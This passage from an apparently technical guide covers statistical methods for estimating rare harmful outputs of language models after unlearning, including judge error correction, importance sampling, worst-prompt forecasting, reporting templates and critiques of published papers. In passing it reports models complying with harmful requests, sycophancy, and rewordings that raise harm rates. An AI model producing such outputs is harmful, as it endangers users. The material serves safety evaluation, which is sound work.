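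People also need to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed. This sample must be large when harm is rare. If they read 300 unflagged outputs and find no harm, up to 1% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which is ten times the true harm rate in the example. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs, as many as an evaluation without a judge would need.

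Two-stage sampling uses human labels more efficiently. The judge scores every output, and people read a larger share of those with higher scores. If output $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being selected for reading, and $y_i$ is 1 when the reader finds it harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate for $N$ outputs is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i\text{ read}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 outputs. People read all 100 that it flags and find 9 harmful, read half of the 400 just below its cut-off and find 2, and read 5% of the other 9,500 and find none. Each of the 2 counts twice because people read only half of that group, so the estimate is 13 in 10,000, or 0.13%. One harmful output in the last group would have counted as 20 and raised the estimate to 0.33%. An audit that deliberately selects hard cases without applying these weights, such as Liu and colleagues' second audit,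 can show how a judge fails but cannot provide an estimate of the harm rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach combines a large set of judge labels with a small random sample that people have also labelled. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's harm rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstates harm in the small one. With $m$ human-labelled outputs, judge labels $\hat y_j$ and human labels $y_j$, the estimate is

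$$\hat p=p_{\text{obs}}-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j-y_j)$$

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires no separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also analyse a refined version, PPI++, which gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

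When harm is rare, however, ignoring the judge may be better than either basic method. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the example after unlearning, with a true harm rate of 0.1%. People label 1,000 outputs, and the judge labels those and 10,000 more. In the last row, people label every output the judge flags and use the rest of their 1,000 labels on randomly chosen unflagged outputs.

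| Method | Approximate standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.33 |
| Human labels alone | 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 0.10 |
| Two-stage sampling | 0.04 |

Basic prediction-powered inference is three times less precise than the human labels alone, because nearly all the judge's flags are false alarms and their number varies by chance. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight of only about 0.08. Two-stage sampling is the most precise because people check the outputs most likely to be harmful. However, its standard error slightly understates the uncertainty, because the audit of about 880 unflagged outputs will usually find no harmful ones, and the upper limit on the rate of missed harm is then still 0.34%.

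Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, the harm rate must exceed about 1%, even with unlimited judge labels. They still prefer this correction because it remains valid when harm is more common in the human-labelled set than in the outputs under test, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. An evaluator could therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on the starting model, which produces more harmful outputs, but only if the judge makes the same errors on the unlearned model.

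### When unlearning changes the judge's errors

That assumption is doubtful because unlearning can make a model produce nonsense, as it did for Yao and colleagues, and a judge may treat nonsense differently from an ordinary refusal.

Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% for the starting model but 3% for the unlearned model's garbled text. The unlearned model's true harm rate of 0.1% then appears as 3.1%. Correcting it with the starting model's error rates gives an estimate of 2.3%, so a 98% reduction looks like 53%. If the judge instead never flagged harmless garbled text, the same correction would give a harm rate of −1.0%.

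Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one model's error rates to correct another's results can reverse a comparison between them. In one test, Mistral Large judged whether two models' answers to biology questions were correct. $Se+Sp-1$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and a shared correction could confidently favour the less accurate model. In simulations with a poor judge whose error rates differed greatly between the models, a shared correction was worse than none. Fiedler recommends estimating $Se+Sp-1$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. The interval must include zero for a correction to be shared, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

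Safety judges show similar variation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that one judge correctly labelled 45% of a Llama model's outputs and 58% of a Gemma model's, in samples split equally between harmful and harmless outputs. A different judge had flagged all of these outputs, so they were harder than average, and the figures are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary outputs. The paper also suggests that defences which make a model produce meaningless text could make judging harder, but it did not test this.

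Emergent misalignment studies usually deal with garbled text by also asking the judge for a coherence score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, both out of 100. This prevents nonsense from counting as harm, but the evaluator has to keep the incoherent answers in the denominator, as Liu and colleagues did. If 600 of the unlearned model's 1,000 responses in the running example were incoherent, dropping them would raise its harm rate from 0.4% to 1% with no change in the number of harmful responses.

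The filter can also discard harmful answers, because a clumsy answer can still contain dangerous instructions. Liu and colleagues' judge rejected more answers as incoherent than people did. For each model, people should therefore read a random sample of the rejected answers as well as the flagged and unflagged ones.

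## Estimating rates too small for direct sampling

Even with a perfect judge, direct sampling becomes impractical once harm is rare enough. If the true harm rate is $p$ and the evaluator draws $n$ independent outputs, the standard error as a share of $p$ is

$$\text{relative error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

To estimate a harm rate $p$ with a relative standard error of 10%, the number of sampled outputs $n$ must be large enough that the expected number of harmful ones, $np$, is about 100. That requires about a million outputs if the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, and 100 million if it is 1 in a million.

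Several newer methods need far fewer outputs, but they don't all estimate the same thing. Some fix the prompt and study the model's possible responses to it, while others study how harm varies across prompts. Suppose one model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm on each of 1,000 prompts, while another has a 10% chance on one prompt and no chance on the rest. Both have an average harm rate of 0.01%, but their highest rates on any single prompt are 0.01% and 10%, respectively.

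### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a variant of the model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives output $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the variant gives it, and $h(x)$ the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After $k$ draws from the variant, the estimated harm rate of the original model is

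$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Each output's weight is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, so an output that the variant produces 1,000 times too often has a weight of 1/1,000.

The estimate is unbiased as long as the variant has some chance of producing every harmful output that the original model could produce. Unrestricted sampling meets this condition in theory, because a language model assigns every possible text a nonzero probability. Settings such as top-p can break the condition by excluding improbable tokens.

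In this invented example, a model can answer a prompt in only three ways:

| Output | Original model | Variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 56% | 1.79 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 4% | 0.0005 |

A hundred draws from the variant give about 40 of answer A and 4 of answer B. The estimate is (40 × 0.0002 + 4 × 0.0005)/100, or 0.01%, which matches the true harm rate. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 160 draws, compared with a million for direct sampling. The savings are much smaller with real models because they can phrase a harmful answer in very many ways.

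Now suppose the variant gives answer B only 0.01% of the time, so its weight is 0.2. In 99% of evaluations with 100 draws, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.008%, a fifth too low. In the other 1%, the estimate is about 0.2%, twenty times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, but a single evaluation will probably give an estimate that is too low. Reducing the relative error to 10% now takes about 40,000 draws.

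Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a rare event, the relevant divergence is between the original model's harmful outputs and the variant's outputs. This gives 10,000 draws for direct sampling at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 2 for the first variant above. These thresholds are where estimates start to become usable, so 10% precision takes more draws. For the second variant, the threshold is only about 8, which looks far too optimistic next to 40,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two figures can differ because the divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, very large weights, while those same weights dominate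 the variance.

### How well it works on language models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests and five chat models that they had already sampled 10,000 times per request. For each model they made a variant that refused less often. Moving a variant further from the original produces more harmful outputs but also makes the weights more uneven, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose a distance that balanced the two. They then drew 1,000 outputs per request from the variant. Most estimates were close to those from direct sampling, and across all their experiments they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

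The comparison leaves out every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful output. For Olmo-3-7B that was 82% of requests, presumably including those with the lowest rates. Direct sampling is also a weak check near its limit, because one harmful output in 10,000 samples gives a 95% exact interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The method therefore has good support for rates of about 1 in 1,000 and some support at 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

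In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied rarer events by choosing ones with independently known probabilities, such as whether particular word fragments appear in the output. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two small models. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, with 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth on average. This is impressive for 128 samples but too imprecise to show whether unlearning halved a harm rate. These events are also much simpler than harm, which a model can express in many ways.

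An accurate estimate of the harm rate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the rates for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without asking it to get around safety training. For Phi-4, the estimated harm rate on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that many were real. In 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output on 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst rewordings.

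### Other methods for a fixed prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the harm rate. A model builds a response one token at a time, so its possible responses form a branching tree, and the probability of each branch can be calculated exactly. Their algorithm searches the branches most likely to contain harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The sum is a lower bound because any harm the search misses would only add to it. For a request about explosives, the algorithm gave a lower bound of 5.95 in 10 million for a small Llama model, while direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses.

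The guarantee depends on the judge, which in most of the experiments was a list of keywords, so a response counted as harmful if it named a certain chemical. The method also assumes that a harmful partial response stays harmful however it continues. Most importantly, a lower bound can refute a claim that unlearning removed all harm, but it can't show that little harm remains.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate a model's rare failure rate by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They sample from a series of blends between the original model and a less safe one, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original, so they extend the line to it. If three equally spaced blends complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time,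 the line would predict 0.01% for the next step toward the original.

On Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to separate prompts that drew compliance at least once in 100,000 samples from those that never did. However, a method can rank prompts well and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten. This method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri drew the importance samples directly from the less safe version, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the line isn't guaranteed to stay straight.

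Another approach samples only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a set of responses partway through, copy those that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others. Copies share the weight of the response they came from, so ten copies of a partial response with weight 0.01 get 0.001 each. The estimate is unbiased even if the method predicts harm badly, although bad predictions make it less precise. The same samples also give an unbiased estimate if the evaluator later changes the definition of harm. This is useful for checking several severity cut-offs, because a variant tuned for one definition may rarely produce what another definition counts as harmful.

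### Methods that vary the prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than the evaluator can test. They start with the probability $p$ of harm on each tested prompt and convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. The forecast for the highest score among $n$ prompts is the point that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

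$$\hat\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

With each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the line gives a highest probability of 0.01% among 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.5 per tenfold increase. The forecast is then 0.4% for 10,000 prompts and 3.4% for 100,000. A model that looks safe on every tested prompt may therefore be much more likely to produce harmful output on a prompt it later receives.

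Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with machine-written requests about dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, and no experiment extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much narrower than harm in general.

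The tested and future prompts also came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can go wrong even then. They split its error into three main parts:

- Noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.
- Curvature can push it either way. If the highest scores rise more slowly than the line as the number of prompts grows, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low.
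- A rare kind of dangerous prompt that is missing from the test makes it too low. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion users' prompts will contain about a hundred.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The measure was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word, so the size of the error may differ for other kinds of harm. But the result is a good reason not to treat the forecast as a cautious upper limit.

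Angell and colleagues used their per-prompt estimates to predict the worst case on unseen prompts, apparently with good results. But they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so nearly every unseen prompt was a rewording of a request they had already tested.

Sequential simulation also varies the prompt, and it can work when the evaluator sees only a model's responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. They used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 6,000 word fragments in reply to an artificial set of prompts. About 10% of prompts drew replies longer than 492 fragments. Among prompts like those, 10% exceeded 1,022, and among prompts like those, 10% exceeded 2,243. About 23% of this last group reached 6,000, so the estimate is

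$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.233=0.000233$$

or 2.33 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, in which direct sampling would be expected to find fewer than one such reply.

The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, as length does. Harm scores are mostly zero, so an evaluator would need a finer score, such as the probability that the response starts by agreeing to the request. The result also applies only to the artificial prompts, as Eshra and colleagues stress. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies importance sampling to prompts in a similar way, for single-token outputs with rates from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

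### Comparing a starting model with an unlearned one

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on an unlearned model. Scholten et al. and Reisizadeh et al. both used direct sampling. Importance sampling seems the best candidate for estimating the average harm rate on a set of prompts, because it estimates that rate directly and has the most evidence behind it. Forecasts of the worst prompt are less suitable for comparing two models. If the forecast for each model could be wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of 100.

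The evaluator estimates each model's harm rate on the same prompts, averages over prompts, and only then divides. Dividing prompt by prompt would give enormous or undefined ratios wherever the starting model is almost never harmful. If the two average rates are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, from separate draws, and their relative errors are $r_1$ and $r_2$, an approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio is

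$$\frac{\hat p_2}{\hat p_1}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model's rate is 50 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%, and the unlearned model's is 4 in 100,000 with a relative error of 30%. The ratio of the unlearned model's rate to the starting model's is 0.08, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.15, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 96%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 outputs from the unlearned model to reach the same 30% relative error. The interval applies only to these prompts, and generalizing to others of the same kind requires the cluster bootstrap.

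The model before unlearning may be a good variant to use for evaluating the unlearned model. It produces harmful outputs more often, the evaluator already has it, and using it doesn't require building a new unsafe model. But any variant can fail to produce some kinds of harmful output that the unlearned model still produces. Unlearning makes this more likely because it tends to remove the most typical harmful outputs first.

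Suppose the starting model gives a common type of harmful answer 0.98% of the time and an unusual type 0.02% of the time. Unlearning cuts the common type to 0.002% but does not change the unusual type, so the true rate falls from 1% to 0.022%, a reduction of 97.8%. If the variant almost never gives the unusual type, the evaluator will probably estimate rates of 0.98% and 0.002% and report a reduction of 99.8%. The true remaining rate is eleven times the estimate. Checking the method against direct sampling on the starting model would not reveal the problem, because the estimate for that model is only 2% too low.

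A better check is to collect harmful outputs from the unlearned model in another way, such as a modest direct sample or human testing, and calculate their weights. A very large weight means that the variant rarely gives that kind of answer. The evaluator can also repeat the estimate with a second variant made in a different way.

Large weights cause trouble even when the variant covers every kind of harm. Yang and colleagues point out that small differences multiply over a long output. If each of 200 word fragments is 5% more probable under the original model than under the variant, the output's weight is about 17,000. A common diagnostic is a version of the effective sample size, calculated here from the weights $w_i$ of the harmful outputs:

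$$\text{effective number of harmful outputs}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If 99 harmful outputs have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only about four. An evaluator should publish this effective sample size with the estimate. A high value does not prove that the estimate is accurate, because the formula uses only the outputs that the variant produced. When answer B failed to appear in the earlier example, as it usually did, all the observed harmful outputs had equal weights, so the effective sample size would have been as high as possible.

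When a sample from the variant contains no harmful outputs, the rule of three puts an upper bound on the variant's harm rate. It bounds the unlearned model's rate only if the evaluator also knows how large the weights could be.

Finally, the judge's false alarms distort the estimate far more than they would in direct sampling. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of 1.79 and a typical harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 100 draws, the estimate jumps from 0.01% to 1.8%. People should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights before anyone relies on the estimate.

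## Reporting the result and its uncertainty

The statistics to report depend on the data and on what the evaluator wants to claim. The table gives a default for each common case.

| Data | Claim | Main effect size | Interval | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, one response per prompt | Harm fell | Risk difference, plus percentage reduction if the starting model gave about 30 harmful responses or more | Newcombe for the difference, Koopman for the ratio | Mid-p McNemar if the models share prompts, otherwise Fisher or Boschloo |
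| Yes-or-no labels, several responses per prompt | Harm fell on prompts of this kind | As above | Paired standard error clustered by prompt, or cluster bootstrap | Permutation test that keeps each prompt's responses together |
| Severity scores | Harm became rarer or milder | Difference in mean severity, beside the harm rate at a fixed cut-off | Cluster bootstrap | The same permutation test, on mean severity |
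| One to five harmful responses | Little harm remains | Harm rate | Beta-binomial, plus the exact limit from prompts | Exact test against a stated limit, counting each prompt once |
| No harmful responses | The harm rate is below a limit | Upper bound on the harm rate | One-sided Clopper–Pearson, counting each prompt once | As above |
| Two rates near zero | The unlearned model is no worse than the reference | Risk difference | 90% interval, compared with a margin | Non-inferiority test (TOST for equivalence) |
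| Several training runs | The method works on models trained this way | Average change in harm rate | t-interval over runs | Sign test or t-test over runs |

One evaluation often needs several rows. The running example needs the second row for the drop in harm, the fourth for the harm that remains and the sixth for the comparison with the reference.

### A good report and a misleading one

A report of the running example could read:

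> Each model answered 200 prompts five times. After unlearning, harmful responses fell from 50 of 1,000 (on 18 prompts) to 4 of 1,000 (on 2 prompts). This is a drop of 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 6.9), or 92% (73% to 98%). Both intervals account for clustering by prompt. On prompts of this kind, the remaining harm rate could be as high as 1.9% under a beta-binomial model, or 3.6% with no assumption about clustering. The reference model gave 1 harmful response in 1,000. Even ignoring clustering, the 90% interval for the difference between the unlearned and reference models (−0.1 to 0.8 points) extends past the preset margin of 0.5, so the data do not show that unlearning matched the reference. Two people who did not know which model wrote each response confirmed that all 55 flagged responses were harmful. They found no harm in 200 unflagged responses from the unlearned model,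 one per prompt (upper limit 1.5%). These results come from one unlearning run.

The clustered intervals also require an invented breakdown of harmful responses by prompt. The starting model gave five harmful responses on each of four prompts, four on each of three, three on each of two, two on each of three, and one on each of six. The unlearned model gave two on each of two prompts that had previously drawn five each. The interval for the percentage reduction is rough because it depends heavily on those two prompts.

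The next report uses the same data, and its arithmetic is correct:

> Unlearning removed 92% of harmful behaviour, a highly significant result (p = 0.00000000002) with a substantial effect size of 0.73. The model is now completely safe on 99% of prompts. It is statistically indistinguishable from a model that never saw the harmful data (p = 0.37). A validated AI judge labelled every response.

| Statement | Fault |
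|---|---|
| "removed 92%" | There are no counts, starting rate or interval, so readers cannot see that the starting rate was only 5%. |
| "p = 0.00000000002" | Fisher's test treats all the responses as independent. The exact McNemar test, which counts each prompt once, gives 0.00003. |
| "effect size of 0.73" | This is Glass's delta with the unlearned model as the control. Cohen's d for the same data is 0.29. |
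| "completely safe on 99% of prompts" | Five harmless responses to a prompt are compatible with a harm rate of up to 45% on that prompt. |
| "statistically indistinguishable" | The test had only about a 10% chance of detecting a fourfold difference. |
| "validated AI judge" | There are no error rates, and nobody seems to have read the flagged responses. |

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for tests that find no harm. A developer would complete it once per model for each category of harm. The first six fields describe the test: the harm category, the procedure, the unit that counts as one trial, the number of trials, the number of harmful outcomes and the number of responses per prompt. Others cover clustering, upper bounds, power, the strength of the evidence and how well the test prompts represent real use. In one field, the developer would state the strongest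 claim that the design supports.

Developers should already have most of this information when an evaluation ends, but they rarely publish it. Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta found only one harm rate with exact counts, and no description of how responses were correlated. The newest document dates from May 2025, so the review does not cover the latest models.

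For unlearning, the most important fields to report are the trial unit, the two counts and the number of responses per prompt. Without them, the result is ambiguous in the same way as the Claude 2 figures. The next most important is the procedure's success rate against a model known to be harmful. In the running example, that is the starting model's rate, 9% of prompts.

However, that field can make the result look stronger than it is. Suppose the unlearned model had given no harmful responses on any of the 200 prompts, and that an acceptable model would fail on 0.5% of them. By Kaur's formula, this result would lower the odds that the model still fails on 9% of prompts by a factor of more than 50 million, but would lower the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of only 2.7. The evaluator should therefore calculate the evidence against the highest failure rate they would accept as well as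 against the starting rate.

Several fields are hard to fill. When no response is harmful, the correlation between responses can't be estimated from the data. The success rate against an acceptable model could be estimated from the reference, but the uncertainty would be wide, since one success in 200 prompts gives an exact interval from 0.01% to 2.8%. The evidence threshold depends on the prior odds and the relative seriousness of each kind of mistake, and a developer and a regulator may well disagree about these. Measuring how far the test prompts differ from real attacks requires a collection of real attacks.

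The template also has no fields for the judge's error rates, the sampling settings or the random seeds, all of which an unlearning report needs. Evaluators should add these, complete the counts for all three models, and publish how many prompts changed from harmful to harmless and the reverse.

### Choices to fix in advance

Before sampling, the evaluator should write down the main measure, the cut-off for counting an output as harmful, the smallest reduction that matters, the stopping rule and how separate harm categories will be treated. Publishing a dated plan like this is called pre-registration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests how the software around a model affects its measured safety, describes pre-registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. The paper lists its 29 pre-registered analytic choices and finds that the choice of scoring method alone can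 create or reverse an apparent effect.

The smallest reduction that matters determines the sample size. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns how much AI helps people do harm, recommends 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with a one-sided test requires about 6,400 independent responses per model at 95% power, compared with about 3,700 at 80%.

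Any equivalence margin also has to suit the starting harm rate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered a margin of two percentage points, which may suit its comparisons but would be far too wide for a starting rate of 1%.

A plan is still useful if the evaluator has to depart from it, provided they say so. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical information that models leave out, lists each registered analysis beside the one its researchers ran. They had planned to give every response in the main run a structured evaluation and to exclude pilot data, but only 245 of the 3,600 responses received structured scores, and the analysis also used 540 scores from a pilot. These departures are large, but readers can judge them because they are disclosed. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing advice, reports that its researchers planned a pre-registration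 but never filed it. Readers have to rely on the timestamps in its code repository, which are weaker evidence than an independent registry but better than none.

### Testing many harm categories

Suppose unlearning has no effect on any of 20 harm categories, and the evaluator tests each at the 0.05 level. On average, one test will be significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

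$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

Fisher's test is conservative when harm is rare. At the 1.8% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false alarm across the categories would be about 30%, which is still far too high for a report that mentions only the category that "improved".

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.0025. With large, equal samples, a category with no harmful responses after unlearning then needs at least ten before it, instead of six, to reach significance by Fisher's test, and many categories will never produce that many.

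The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, rather than the chance of any false finding. The evaluator sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and no larger one meets its threshold, all three categories count, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* applies this procedure within groups of outcomes declared beforehand.

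*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, and recommends publishing both raw and corrected p-values. For unlearning, it seems sensible to require a claimed reduction in a particular harm category to survive the correction, but to run a follow-up test on any apparent increase, even one that does not survive it. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by naming overall harm as the main measure and treating the categories as exploratory.

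### When to stop sampling

Suppose an evaluator keeps sampling until a harmful response appears, after $N$ responses, and reports a harm rate of $1/N$. If the true rate is $p$ and the responses are independent, the average reported rate is

$$\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

For a true rate of 0.1%, this is 0.69%, nearly seven times too high. The bias arises because a harmful response sometimes appears early by chance. About 10% of the time, one appears within the first 105 responses, and the evaluator reports a rate of about 1% or more. An evaluator who wants to stop after a set number $r$ of harmful responses can choose $r \geq 2$ and report $(r-1)/(N-1)$, which is unbiased.

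Developers may be tempted to rerun a failed test until it finds no harmful responses. A model with a harm rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of giving 1,000 harmless responses. If the developer reruns the test with fresh samples whenever it fails, up to ten times, the chance of getting a clean result rises to about 40%. The published upper bound of 0.3% would then be wrong far more often than its 95% confidence level implies. The evaluator should fix the number of prompts and responses in advance and report every test, including any run on earlier versions of the model.

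### How recent unlearning papers report uncertainty

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The unlearning papers below are too few for a comparable percentage, but their statistical reporting varies widely.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested a method meant to remove dangerous skills without harming related legitimate ones. On 519 prompts not used in training, a Qwen model's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, which the paper reports as a 91.4% reduction. The paper gives no counts or intervals, but readers can calculate them from the number of prompts. The percentages correspond to 93 and 8 harmful responses, and if the prompts are independent, the 95% interval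 for the reduction is about 82% to 96%. The paper also says the method's rate is nearly three times lower than that of a simpler version, which gave 22 harmful responses. The interval for that ratio is about 1.2 to 6.

The choice of main measure matters more here than the interval. When Ronchetti put one harmless example before each request, the unlearned model complied 15.8% of the time. The reduction across all four prompt formats was 56%. The paper reports these figures too, but a reader who remembers only the 91.4% will overestimate how well the unlearning worked.

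Error bars can also mislead if they do not measure what readers expect. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tuned each unlearning method over 30 trials to minimise the measure they report, and their error bars show the standard deviation across the "top 10 runs". If those are the ten best tuning trials, the bars show the spread among selected results rather than how much a new run would vary. The evaluation sets are also small, with 95 to 200 items. The main conclusion is probably safe, because their method's advantage over the best competitor was at least fourfold in all 15 comparisons, but the bars don't help much in judging closer results.

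Many papers run very few seeds, and some report only the average. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) gives averages over three seeds to three decimal places with no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether scores of 0.659 and 0.670 for two competing methods differ by more than chance. The main results of *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) come from single runs because of the compute required. It uses three seeds for one representative comparison, where its unlearning score improved by 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The effect on relearning was less stable, at −0.101 with a standard deviation of 0.032. A 95% t-interval from three seeds would run from −0.18 to −0.02, which makes the direction of the effect fairly clear but leaves its size uncertain.

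Limited compute is a weaker reason to use only one training seed when the model is small. Lanyon and colleagues report that training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU took about ten minutes. Researchers who can run only one seed can at least state what their uncertainty estimates leave out. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses one training seed, reports paired bootstrap intervals and McNemar tests over its test questions, and states that these do not measure variation between seeds. The amount of variation between seeds can also depend on when researchers measure it. Yu and colleagues repeated one experiment with four seeds and found that the 95% intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened.

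Audits of automated judges are often hard to use when harm is rare. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning in models that handle both images and text. They supplemented two automated judges with three blinded human annotators and report a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, but even a high value does not show the false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret a harm rate near zero. Arawjo advises researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, because for many measures of agreement the risk of false positives is highest when agreement is "almost perfect".

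Arawjo's software corrects for judge bias using a small set of human labels, 25 in one example. That will rarely work for an unlearned model, because at a harm rate of 0.4%, a random sample of 25 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing at least one harmful output. People therefore also need to read the outputs the judge flags.

Better reporting need not take much space. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026), a study of image classifiers, gives a mean and standard deviation over three seeds for every result, including those for the retrained reference model. In one test, the reference model's accuracy on the forgotten images was 94.2% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so readers can see that the unlearned model's 95.3% is within one standard deviation of the reference's mean. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending chatbots over long conversations,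 gives the number of dialogues in each test, Wilson intervals for the individual rates and a clustered bootstrap interval for the average. It also identifies the one result based on 300 dialogues instead of 537, and that result has a wider interval.
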